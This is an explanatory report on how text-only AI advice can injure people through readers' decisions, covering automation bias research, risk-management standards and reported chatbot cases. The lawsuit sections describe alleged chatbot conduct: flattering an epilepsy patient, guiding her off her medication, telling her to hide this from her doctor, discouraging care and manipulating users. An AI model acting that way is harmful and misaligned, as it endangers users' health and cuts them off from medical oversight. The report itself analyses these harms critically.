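# Can text-only AI outputs cause physical harm through human readers' decisions?

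## What display-only AI is, and the steps from text to injury

A display-only AI system, also called an advisory system, only gives a person something to read, and the person decides what to do. Examples include a program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor and a chatbot that answers a parent's question about a child's fever. Such systems can lead to physical harm if the text is wrong and the reader acts on it, though people often call them safe because they cannot inject a drug or move a machine. Most of the evidence on how often this harm happens comes from medicine, where clinicians have worked with computer advice for decades and a wrong decision can injure someone within hours.

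In an automated insulin pump, a sensor under the skin measures the patient's glucose every few minutes, a program calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it, often while the patient is asleep. If the program miscalculates, insulin enters the body before anyone has seen the dose. If the same program only showed its dose on a phone, it would be just as likely to miscalculate, but the patient would have to read the dose, accept it and inject the insulin. Whether a system is display-only depends on what it connects to, not on which model it runs. Software that drafts a prescription for a doctor to sign is display-only, but it would no longer be if it sent the prescription to the pharmacy by itself.

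### The case for calling it safe

Text on a screen can harm a patient only through somebody's decision. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, the Johner Institute's explainer for medical device manufacturers, states that "no one can be directly harmed by incorrect information or display". In a hospital, the person deciding has trained for years, has usually examined the patient, can check the full record or a textbook, and is accountable for the result. Doctors have always worked with fallible sources, including colleagues, reference books and laboratory reports with misprinted values. Nobody considers a textbook with an error in it a dangerous machine, because a competent person can reject a wrong statement from any source.

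American regulators accept a version of this argument. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that some software that advises health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. One condition for this exclusion is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

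A competent reader can reject a wrong sentence, but the safety of the system depends on how often readers actually do. Readers may also be unable to catch some errors even in principle. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which follow none. If all of a system's errors were random, judging case by case would not help, so the reader's best policy would be to always follow the system if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never if it is less accurate. A reader who applied this policy to a system more accurate than they are would accept all of its mistakes.

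### What people read

Diagnostic and treatment advice is the most familiar kind of display-only output. The software takes in symptoms, test results and medical history, and returns a list of possible diagnoses or a suggested drug. The doctor often already has an opinion and can compare it with the output.

Record summaries and clinical notes put the reader in a weaker position. A doctor reads a summary instead of a two-hundred-page record, and if the summary leaves out a kidney disease, nothing on the screen shows the omission. When software drafts a reply to a patient's question, the draft has two readers, the clinician who edits and sends it and the patient who acts on it. When a chatbot answers patients directly, the patient is the only reader and may not have the training to judge the answer.

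Much of this has long existed as clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. The FDA's examples, taken from a 2014 federal report, include alerts and reminders, sets of standard orders for a given condition, patient summaries, documentation templates, and diagnostic support. Many of the older tools apply fixed rules. For example, if a doctor orders a drug that interacts with another on the patient's medication list, a warning appears, and a programmer can identify the rule that produced it.

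Large language models (LLMs) have widened the range of display-only AI. Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text until it can produce new text, fragment by fragment, in response to what a user types. ChatGPT runs on such models. The same model can summarise a record, draft a reply and answer a patient's questions, and its prose is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. Its errors include hallucinations, which are statements that neither the source nor the facts support, and missing facts, which are important details in the source that the summary or note leaves out.

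Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Health questions are only part of that use, but even a small share of it amounts to a great many pieces of advice.

### How the reader can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions and discount evidence against them. Research on it began largely in aviation before moving into medicine. The FDA describes two types of error that it causes among clinicians. In an error of commission, the reader follows wrong advice, as when a doctor orders ten times the proper dose because the screen shows it. In an error of omission, the reader fails to act because the system did not prompt them to. For example, a doctor who relies on interaction warnings sees none, assumes the drugs are safe together, and does not look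 them up. A display-only system can therefore contribute to an injury by failing to show a warning.

A reader makes an error of omission when they have reasons to act from outside the text but don't act on them. This is easy to confuse with a fact missing from the text, which even a careful reader may have no way to notice without another source.

The FDA says urgency makes automation bias worse because the user has no time to consider other information. It therefore does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions leaves the clinician free to review the basis of a recommendation. This means the agency relies on the human reader only where the reader has time. MedTech Intelligence reports that the AI committee of AAMI, an American standards organisation for medical technology, listed "overtrust" among the risks that are new or greater with AI devices, along with bias and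 data security.

Readers also make mistakes by rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, calls this under-reliance, and defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice. A doctor who ignored every AI suggestion would never over-rely on one, but the doctor's patients would lose whatever good the correct suggestions could have done.

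### Measuring reliance: RAIR and RSR

Counting how often readers agree with the AI doesn't separate good judgement from bad. If a doctor and a program both diagnose pneumonia, the doctor may have followed the program or thought of pneumonia first. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and answer again. They calculate their two proposed measures only from cases in which the first answer differs from the advice.

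Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often readers switched to the AI's answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they kept their own answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and a perfect reader would score 1 on each.

Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia, first alone and then with a program's opinion on the screen.

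| First answer and advice | Patients | What the doctor does next | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | Keeps the answer | 65 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 20 | Switches in 12 | 12 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer in 7 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

RAIR is 12/20, or 0.6, and RSR is 7/10, or 0.7. The doctor was right for 75 patients alone and is right for 84 with the program. But three patients whom the doctor had diagnosed correctly now have a wrong diagnosis because of what the screen showed. The program alone was right for 85 patients, one more than the doctor and program together. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results better than either the person or the AI achieves separately, so this doctor would fall just short of that standard.

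The measures come from a study in which Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with advice from a classifier that was 86% accurate. They chose the sixteen reviews for each participant so that the advice was wrong for half of them. This produced many errors to observe, but people may grow warier when advice is wrong half the time than when it is wrong one time in twenty. A more basic limit is that both measures, RAIR and RSR, require people to give an answer before they see the advice. A doctor reading a summary of an unfamiliar patient's record has no earlier view of it to change, so the measures suit diagnostic advice much better than summaries and notes.

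### From wrong text to an injured patient

In a hypothetical case, a patient with a severe penicillin allergy comes into hospital with a chest infection, and software summarises the patient's record for the doctor on duty. Six things must happen for the patient to be injured.

1. The text is wrong or incomplete. The summary states that the patient has no drug allergies, or leaves allergies out.
2. The reader believes it. The doctor takes the patient to have no allergy.
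3. Checking fails. The doctor does not open the allergy list or ask the patient, or asks and gets a confused answer.
4. The reader acts. The doctor prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.
5. Nobody intercepts. The pharmacist does not query the order, and the nurse does not notice the patient's allergy wristband.
6. The patient is injured. The patient takes the drug and has a severe allergic reaction. Another patient with the same note in the record might have had a rash or nothing at all.

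The second step, belief, can be fairly weak. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. People sometimes follow an adviser they do not much trust. For example, a tired doctor may sign off on what the software recommends despite doubts about the software.

Engineers can describe sequences like this using terms from ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). Manufacturers use this international standard to manage the risks of their devices, and it expressly covers software. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO's companion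 guidance for devices that use machine learning leaves the standard's requirements unchanged.

In the penicillin case, the harm is the allergic reaction and the hazardous situation is the patient taking the drug. The hazard is harder to identify. In a very similar example from the Johner Institute, a software bug causes the wrong medicine to be displayed, and a patient takes it and goes into allergic shock. The bug, the display and the medicine all fit ISO's definition of a hazard. Some companies therefore use a stricter definition that counts only the last cause before the hazardous situation, which makes the medicine the hazard and the display only a step leading to it. Others count the outward fault of the device, which makes the display the hazard.

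Under the first of these conventions, text is never a hazard, but this changes very little because the manufacturer still has to follow the whole chain. Van Vroonhoven, who led the working group responsible for the standard when he wrote *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, explains that manufacturers must identify the reasonably foreseeable sequences of events that can end in a hazardous situation. ISO also requires them to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that they did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, whether by professionals or lay people. For example, it is highly predictable that some busy doctors will not check a summary against the record.

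The order in which manufacturers should try to reduce risk is also relevant to the reader's role. Van Vroonhoven says they should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures such as barriers and alarms, and then give users information where the first two steps do not reduce the risk enough. This information includes warnings, training, and the line under a chatbot's answer that tells people to verify it.

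### Counting the injuries

The steps lead to a simple product:

**injuries = pieces of advice × share wrong × share of wrong advice followed × share not intercepted × share that injures**

The third factor, the share of wrong advice followed, covers belief, failed checking and action together, since these are hard to observe apart. Experiments on clinicians mostly measure this factor. With figures invented purely for the arithmetic:

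1,000,000 × 5% × 35% × 50% × 1% = 87.5

Of a million pieces of advice, 50,000 are wrong, and readers follow 17,500 of those. Colleagues, pharmacists or patients stop half of the resulting decisions, so 8,750 reach a patient. One in a hundred of these causes an injury, which makes 87 or 88 injuries, or about one for every 11,400 pieces of advice.

The same calculation fits the standard's approach. Van Vroonhoven splits the probability of harm into P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the probability that the situation then leads to harm, so that P = P1 × P2. Here P1 is 5% × 35% × 50%, or 0.875%, and P2 is 1%. The human check affects only P1, because once the patient has swallowed the wrong drug, nothing the reader might have noticed earlier changes P2.

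Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the injuries. A developer could do this by cutting the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, and a hospital could do it by raising the share of wrong decisions that its staff intercept from 50% to 75%. But if the error rate fell to 1% while use grew tenfold, injuries would double to 175, even though each piece of advice would be far safer. People who disagree about the danger may therefore both have correct figures, if one cites the tiny risk per answer and the other the number of people injured.

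A doctor's answer can match an AI's wrong advice without the AI having caused the mistake. In the pneumonia example, the program was wrong for 15 patients, and the doctor's final answer matched the wrong advice for eight of them, or 53%. For five of those eight, the doctor had made the same mistake alone. The other three, 20% of the 15, got a wrong diagnosis because of the program. The 20% figure is the better starting point for counting injuries the AI causes, though it may be somewhat too low, because a doctor who was wrong but unsure might have ordered another test if the program hadn't agreed.

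The product also counts a rash and a death as one injury each, whereas risk in ISO's sense includes severity. It does not subtract the injuries that good advice prevents, such as those among the 12 patients whose diagnosis the program corrected. And it covers only text that is wrong or incomplete, so it excludes injuries that occur because a reader misunderstands a correct answer.

This calculation's largest assumption is that the steps are independent. The product would be exact if each share were measured only on cases that had passed the previous step. Interception, for instance, would be measured only on errors that had already fooled a doctor. In practice the figures come from separate studies of separate groups, so multiplying them treats an error that got past the doctor as no harder to catch than any other, though it may well be harder. If the pharmacist checks the amoxicillin order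 against the same faulty summary the doctor read, the share not intercepted is close to 100%, and the total is nearly twice the invented figure of 87.5.

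## Reported injuries, and why few can be traced

The total of 87.5 injuries is based on invented figures, and nobody can yet replace them with a real count. Counting injuries from AI text requires deciding which injuries the text caused. A person who consults a chatbot and then falls ill may have misread a correct answer, ignored a wrong one, or fallen ill for an unrelated reason. Five tests help to separate these possibilities.

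1. The text was wrong, or it left out something the reader needed to know.
2. The person who made the decision read it.
3. That person acted on it. Staying at home because of a reassuring answer counts as acting.
4. The act injured someone, and the injury was not simply the course the illness would have taken anyway.
5. Without the text, the reader would probably not have acted in the same way.

The fifth test is usually the hardest. In the pneumonia example, the doctor's first answers showed which mistakes the program had caused. Outside experiments, people rarely record a first answer, so investigators have to infer it from what the reader said and did beforehand. Courts have their own rules on causation, which differ from these tests.

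The public evidence comes mainly from case reports and legal complaints. In a case report, doctors describe a patient they treated, with the test results, in a medical journal. A complaint is the document one side's lawyers write to open a lawsuit, and everything in it is an allegation until a court examines it. But a complaint may include long excerpts from the conversation with the chatbot, which the best-known case report could not include.

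### The man who replaced his table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he didn't report taking any medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

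The doctors' first clue was a blood chloride reading of 126 mmol/L, well above the normal range of 98 to 108, although his sodium was normal. The usual laboratory method overstates chloride when the blood contains a lot of bromide. After consulting poison control specialists, the doctors settled on bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. The man's bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the top of the reference range, 7.3 mg/L.

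As he recovered, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to eliminate chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. The case report gives no daily dose. He spent three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after discharge he was stable without antipsychotic medication.

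The injury is very well documented. The blood level shows that he took the bromide, and his symptoms eased as it left his body. The evidence of what the AI wrote is much weaker, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They have only his recollection of reading that bromide can replace chloride, and they say this substitution was likely meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been correct, and the mistake was applying it to food.

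Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, to get an idea of what the man might have read. The response included bromide and noted that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Those omissions could leave a lay reader unaware of the risk. The test is only indirect evidence of what the man read, because the doctors could not tell whether he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and each response depends on the earlier messages in the conversation.

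The fifth test suggests that the text mattered. The man had decided to give up chloride before he consulted ChatGPT, but he still needed a substitute, and the doctors think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide. He might, however, have found it through an ordinary web search. ChatGPT probably contributed to this injury, but nobody can establish that its answer was wrong.

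Retellings tend to omit this uncertainty. Digital Trends, for instance, reported in 2026 that ChatGPT had told the man to swap table salt for sodium bromide. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticised a *New York Post* headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalising a journal article.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, referred a reporter for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* to its service terms. According to *Diagnostic dilemma*, a later Live Science article on the same case, the company also said it was working to reduce the risks and to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. The terms quoted in the later article are for ChatGPT for Healthcare, and they call for users to exercise "independent professional judgment" about a patient. A clinician can do that, but a man planning his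 own diet could not be expected to, even one who had studied nutrition in college.

### The pastor with blood clots in his lungs

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* sets out his allegations. Winters began using GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, in June 2024, at first to ask about geography, politics and the Bible. Later he shared lab results and scans, and the chatbot produced a diagnosis of dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure.

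In June 2025 Winters had repeated spells of dizziness and unstable blood pressure, one of which made him stop mid-sermon. He alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly told him he was safe, supported a "recliner-based" recovery at home, and suggested that his condition would be serious only after many more episodes. On 13 July, after weeks of limiting his movement, he developed severe chest pain and shortness of breath. Hospital doctors found a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lung arteries by blood clots.

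If the complaint reports the messages accurately, the first three tests look fairly easy to meet. A doctor would normally want to examine a patient with those symptoms, and Winters says he followed the advice for weeks.

The fourth is harder because there are two accounts of how the advice injured him. According to the complaint, his doctors concluded that the embolism probably developed because he had been immobile for so long, which would make the advice to rest a cause of the clots. But in a press release, Winters said he had had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks and that ChatGPT had attributed them to something else. On this account, he already had the clots, and the harm came from delayed treatment. Both could be partly true if small clots came first and the weeks in a recliner made them worse. A court would need medical evidence about when the clots formed, and if they formed early,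 the advice caused less of the injury.

It is also unclear what Winters would have done without the chatbot. eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that ChatGPT initially told him to see a physician, and that friends and family urged him to seek care. Winters alleges that in later conversations ChatGPT dropped this instruction and encouraged him to ignore his friends and family. He may have been reluctant to see a doctor anyway, or he might have listened to his family if the chatbot had not kept contradicting them. The full message history might settle this, for example if it showed him planning to go to hospital and then changing his mind after a reply.

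OpenAI responded that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. These reports date from July, when the suit was filed and no court had yet tested the allegations.

### The woman who stopped her epilepsy medicine

The most detailed record of a chatbot's advice comes from a lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had severe epilepsy and took 400 mg of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026, and City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* outlines the case. Amazon told Wan in late 2025 that she would lose her job, and she feared the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. Her parents allege that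 in January 2026 GPT-4o produced a day-by-day schedule that reduced her dose to zero in about 25 days. She took her last dose around 10 February and died on or about 12 February.

Reporters at *The New York Times* read Wan's chat logs, and Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* summarises what they found. When she asked about reducing her dose from 400 to 300 mg, the chatbot replied that this was reasonable and achievable. It first advised her to see a doctor, but within hours it was praising her for no longer relying on a doctor's prescription. Four days into the reduction she felt confused while typing, and the next day she found herself in bed without knowing how she had got there. The chatbot described these episodes as signs that her brain was adjusting. The Hebrew-language ynet article *Don't Tell the Doctor* (2026) reports that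 the conversations about her medication schedule were in Chinese, so English quotations from them are translations.

There is good evidence that the advice was wrong. Wan's neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told the *Times* that he would not have considered reducing the drug for a patient like her, and that advising her to stop it would have been malpractice. A test after her death found lamotrigine at about a fifth of the lower limit of the usual therapeutic range, which is evidence that she followed the schedule.

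The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). People with epilepsy can die this way while taking their medicine, so the diagnosis alone does not show that stopping the drug killed her. Wan's illness was severe, and she had taken disability leave in 2021 after it worsened. But she had just stopped a drug that her neurologist considered effective, and was describing symptoms that resembled her previous seizures. The timing makes it likely that stopping the drug contributed to her death, although a court will probably hear expert evidence on both sides.

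The *Times* counted at least 158 occasions on which Wan raised worries about reducing the lamotrigine, and near the end she asked whether she should take it again. The chatbot replied, "Maintain 0 mg tomorrow." Her repeated doubts show that she had not firmly made up her mind, so a different answer could well have changed what she did. OpenAI could argue that she might have reduced the lamotrigine anyway, because she had her own reasons for wanting a lower dose. When a doctor prescribed an antidepressant in May 2025, she was the one who asked whether she could cut the pills without telling the doctor, and the chatbot agreed. Her case is still stronger evidence on the fifth test than either of the other two.

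According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents also allege that the chatbot told her not to mention the reduction at a primary care appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed her falling drug levels. If they are right, the steps in the earlier calculation were not independent in her case, because the chatbot's text both led her to stop the drug and made it harder for a doctor to find out.

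OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said Wan had used an older model that is no longer available. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after she is thought to have died. It also said newer models are better at recognising situations that may need urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. The claim about newer models is relevant to the risk today, but not to what caused her death. By early November 2026 OpenAI had not filed an answer in court, no judge had ruled on the allegations, and the suit was part of a coordinated group of product liability claims over GPT-4o.

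### Other suits, hazard lists and incident databases

Another family sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the family alleges that on the day of his overdose ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested he could add Benadryl. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports the family's claim that Nelson trusted ChatGPT to help him experiment with drugs safely because he believed it had access to everything on the internet. He was therefore already willing to take drugs, so the fifth test narrows to whether he would have taken this particular combination without the advice.

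Another group of lawsuits concerns suicide and delusions. Fortune (2025) reported that seven were filed together in California in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that GPT-4o was psychologically manipulative. Unlike the harm from a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis, this harm may come from the whole relationship with the chatbot rather than from any one false statement, so the first test fits it poorly.

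Incident databases collect reports of all these kinds, but an entry does not establish that AI caused an injury. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers press reports about AI incidents. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026), for example, is based on an article about a legal complaint. The explanation of the entry's label states that use of ChatGPT "directly led to harm", but the next sentence describes the effect of the chatbot's outputs as alleged.

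eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a non-profit that studies healthcare safety, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI draws up the list with input from engineers, scientists and clinicians. The ranking is a judgement about where harm is likely, not a count of injured patients.

In every case described here, the person hurt was the reader. None involved a clinician who read wrong AI text and injured a patient as a result. The absence of such cases is only weak evidence that these injuries are rare, because they would be even harder to recognise than injuries to readers.

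### Why cases go uncounted

In the penicillin example, the patient's chart would show that a doctor prescribed amoxicillin to someone with a known allergy, which an investigator would see as an ordinary prescribing error. Charts often don't record what a clinician read before making a decision, so nothing would connect the order to the software unless the hospital had kept the summary as it appeared on the doctor's screen, or the doctor remembered and mentioned it.

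When a patient consults a chatbot directly, there may be no medical record of the advice. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, *Nature Health*, 2026) compares this with older sources of harm: a doctor who advises a patient makes a chart entry, a harmful drug leads to an adverse-event report, and a misleading advertisement stays where regulators can see it. A chatbot conversation rarely leaves any such record. The paper gives two reasons why it's difficult to connect an injury to a particular answer. The company that runs the chatbot can see the exchange, but doctors and outside researchers cannot. Users also often have no reason to complain, because a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. A user who was wrongly reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with the conversation.

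DeVerna and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that no record exists outside the platform. Wan's messages survived, but they became public only after a death and a great deal of work by reporters. The people who investigate injuries don't routinely receive such records. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) similarly argues that after a catastrophe, hardly anyone is likely to search the patient's chat history.

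Patients who value privacy may also prefer not to mention the chatbot to a doctor afterwards. In a survey of American adults in early 2026, cited by DeVerna and colleagues, 36% of those who used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately.

The reported injuries are therefore an unusual sample. Bromism is rare enough to make doctors search for an explanation, and it produces a strange blood result. If a chatbot had persuaded the same man to ignore chest pain, he might have arrived with a heart attack, and the staff would have had little reason to ask what he had been reading. Injuries from delayed care are probably harder to find because they look like the ordinary course of a disease.

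Doctors and patients report suspected drug reactions, and the accumulated reports can reveal patterns of harm that no single doctor could recognise. DeVerna and colleagues say that no equivalent rules cover AI-generated health content. Hospital software is at least used in a setting with licensing, device regulation and institutional review, but consumer chatbots are used outside it. DeVerna and colleagues propose that users should have a right to their own health conversations, so that they can show them to a doctor, and that someone should collect and investigate harmful exchanges as regulators do with drug reactions. Companies would also disclose the exchanges they flag internally.

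DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that a company reporting on itself decides what counts as a harm, so they also want independent researchers to have access. Yang, a co-author, said in Independent en Español's *IA y salud* that companies have little commercial incentive to build such a reporting system. Outside access also raises a privacy problem, because health conversations contain symptoms, diagnoses and other private details.

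Without such a system, few injuries can be traced, so the handful of public cases is compatible with very different injury rates. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to IBTimes UK. If an answer led to injury for one in a million of them each week, there would be about 15,600 injuries a year. At one in a billion, there would be about 16.

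Counting everyone who fell ill after using a chatbot would overstate the harm. Among 300 million people, some will have a stroke or a seizure within days of asking a health question, whatever the answer was. CTV News reported a Canadian survey in which people who had followed AI health advice were five times more likely to say that they had suffered a bad reaction or other negative effect on their health as a result. The survey relied on people's own accounts, which were not checked against their medical records or the advice they received. People who turn to a chatbot for treatment advice may also be sicker to begin with, and so more likely to get worse whatever they read.

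## How clinicians respond to wrong advice

None of the public cases involves a clinician who read wrong AI text and then injured a patient, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments. Researchers give doctors or nurses a case with advice the researchers know is wrong, and record what the participants decide. This measures the share of wrong advice that readers follow, which is the third factor in the earlier calculation, where we used an invented figure of 35%. Depending on the study, that share could appear to be anywhere from about 7% to about 80%. Some of the variation comes from differences between readers and tasks, but much of it comes from what the researchers compared.

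### Why people defer to a machine

In early aviation research, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka had people work in flight simulators with automated aids that were usually, but not always, right. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they already have. A pilot who makes this mistake follows the aid without weighing it against the instruments, and may never look at them.

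Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained this through attention in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, they argued that automation bias and complacency both result in a lack of monitoring, with inattention playing the central role. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as checking an automated system less often than one should, with performance suffering as a result. People with several tasks have to divide their attention, and a system that seldom fails seems the safest one to neglect.

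An eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026) comes close to directly observing how clinicians respond to wrong advice. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they read without it, but only 39% when they read with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. The readers' misses were errors of omission. The study was small and used an unusually high number of AI errors, but unlike many studies of wrong advice, it compared the same readers on the same images with and without the AI.

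Not checking also saves effort. Suppose a program is wrong in one case out of 200 and a proper check takes three minutes. A doctor who checks every case will spend ten hours for each error she finds. If she stops checking, she saves those hours, and usually nothing bad happens.

A run of correct answers builds trust in the same way. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports an experiment that varied an aid's reliability. People detected more of its failures when it failed more often, but even with an unreliable aid they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand.

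Operators may also overestimate a system's competence. In medicine, the belief that a system is highly competent can be correct on average. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors were given difficult written cases. The LLM GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources. A doctor who knows of such results has a fair reason to defer, but an average is little help in deciding whether a particular answer is wrong.

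In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed doctors advice about X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount under either label, and sizeable groups of both radiologists and less specialised doctors followed it repeatedly. Belief in the machine's superiority therefore cannot fully explain why doctors follow wrong AI advice. They seem to defer to advice in general when they are uncertain, whether it comes from an AI or a person.

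Another explanation is shared responsibility. When two people check the same thing, each may leave some of the work to the other. A doctor may assume the software would have caught a problem, while the company that sells it relies on the doctor to catch the software's mistakes. Sánchez notes that an identifiable clinician is accountable for an unassisted decision, whereas accountability for algorithmic advice is spread over developers, hospitals and users. None of the medical experiments described here isolates this effect, so it is unclear how much it adds to the other effects.

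### Radiologists and a simulated AI

The best-known medical experiment predates the widespread use of LLMs in hospitals. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

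The 11 inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion and 19.8% of those with a wrong one. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for the 11 moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the five very experienced ones. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job. Readers became faster as the experiment went on, perhaps because they were checking less or because they had got used to the software.

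Inexperienced radiologists were right on about 80% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Part of that difference comes from correct suggestions helping the readers, though people often describe it all as damage from wrong ones. The researchers acknowledged, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, that they did not compare either result with reading without AI. If, to take an invented figure, the radiologists would have been right on 60% of these images without AI, then correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. They would also have made some of the same mistakes unaided, as the doctor in the pneumonia example did.

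The direction of the error also matters for the patient, and a count of wrong answers does not show it. A category that is too high tends to lead to tests and biopsies the woman did not need, while one that is too low can delay cancer treatment. Inexperienced readers were more strongly swayed than experienced ones when the suggested category was too high.

### Doctors with ChatGPT

The closest equivalent for LLMs is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues. *NEJM AI* published the final version in 2026 under a slightly different title. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them, and how to judge their output critically. This training made them better prepared than most doctors who use a chatbot at work.

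Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, the doctors could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as well as conventional reference sources. Half of them received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put clinically significant errors into three of the six. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

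Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group given flawed recommendations, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points.

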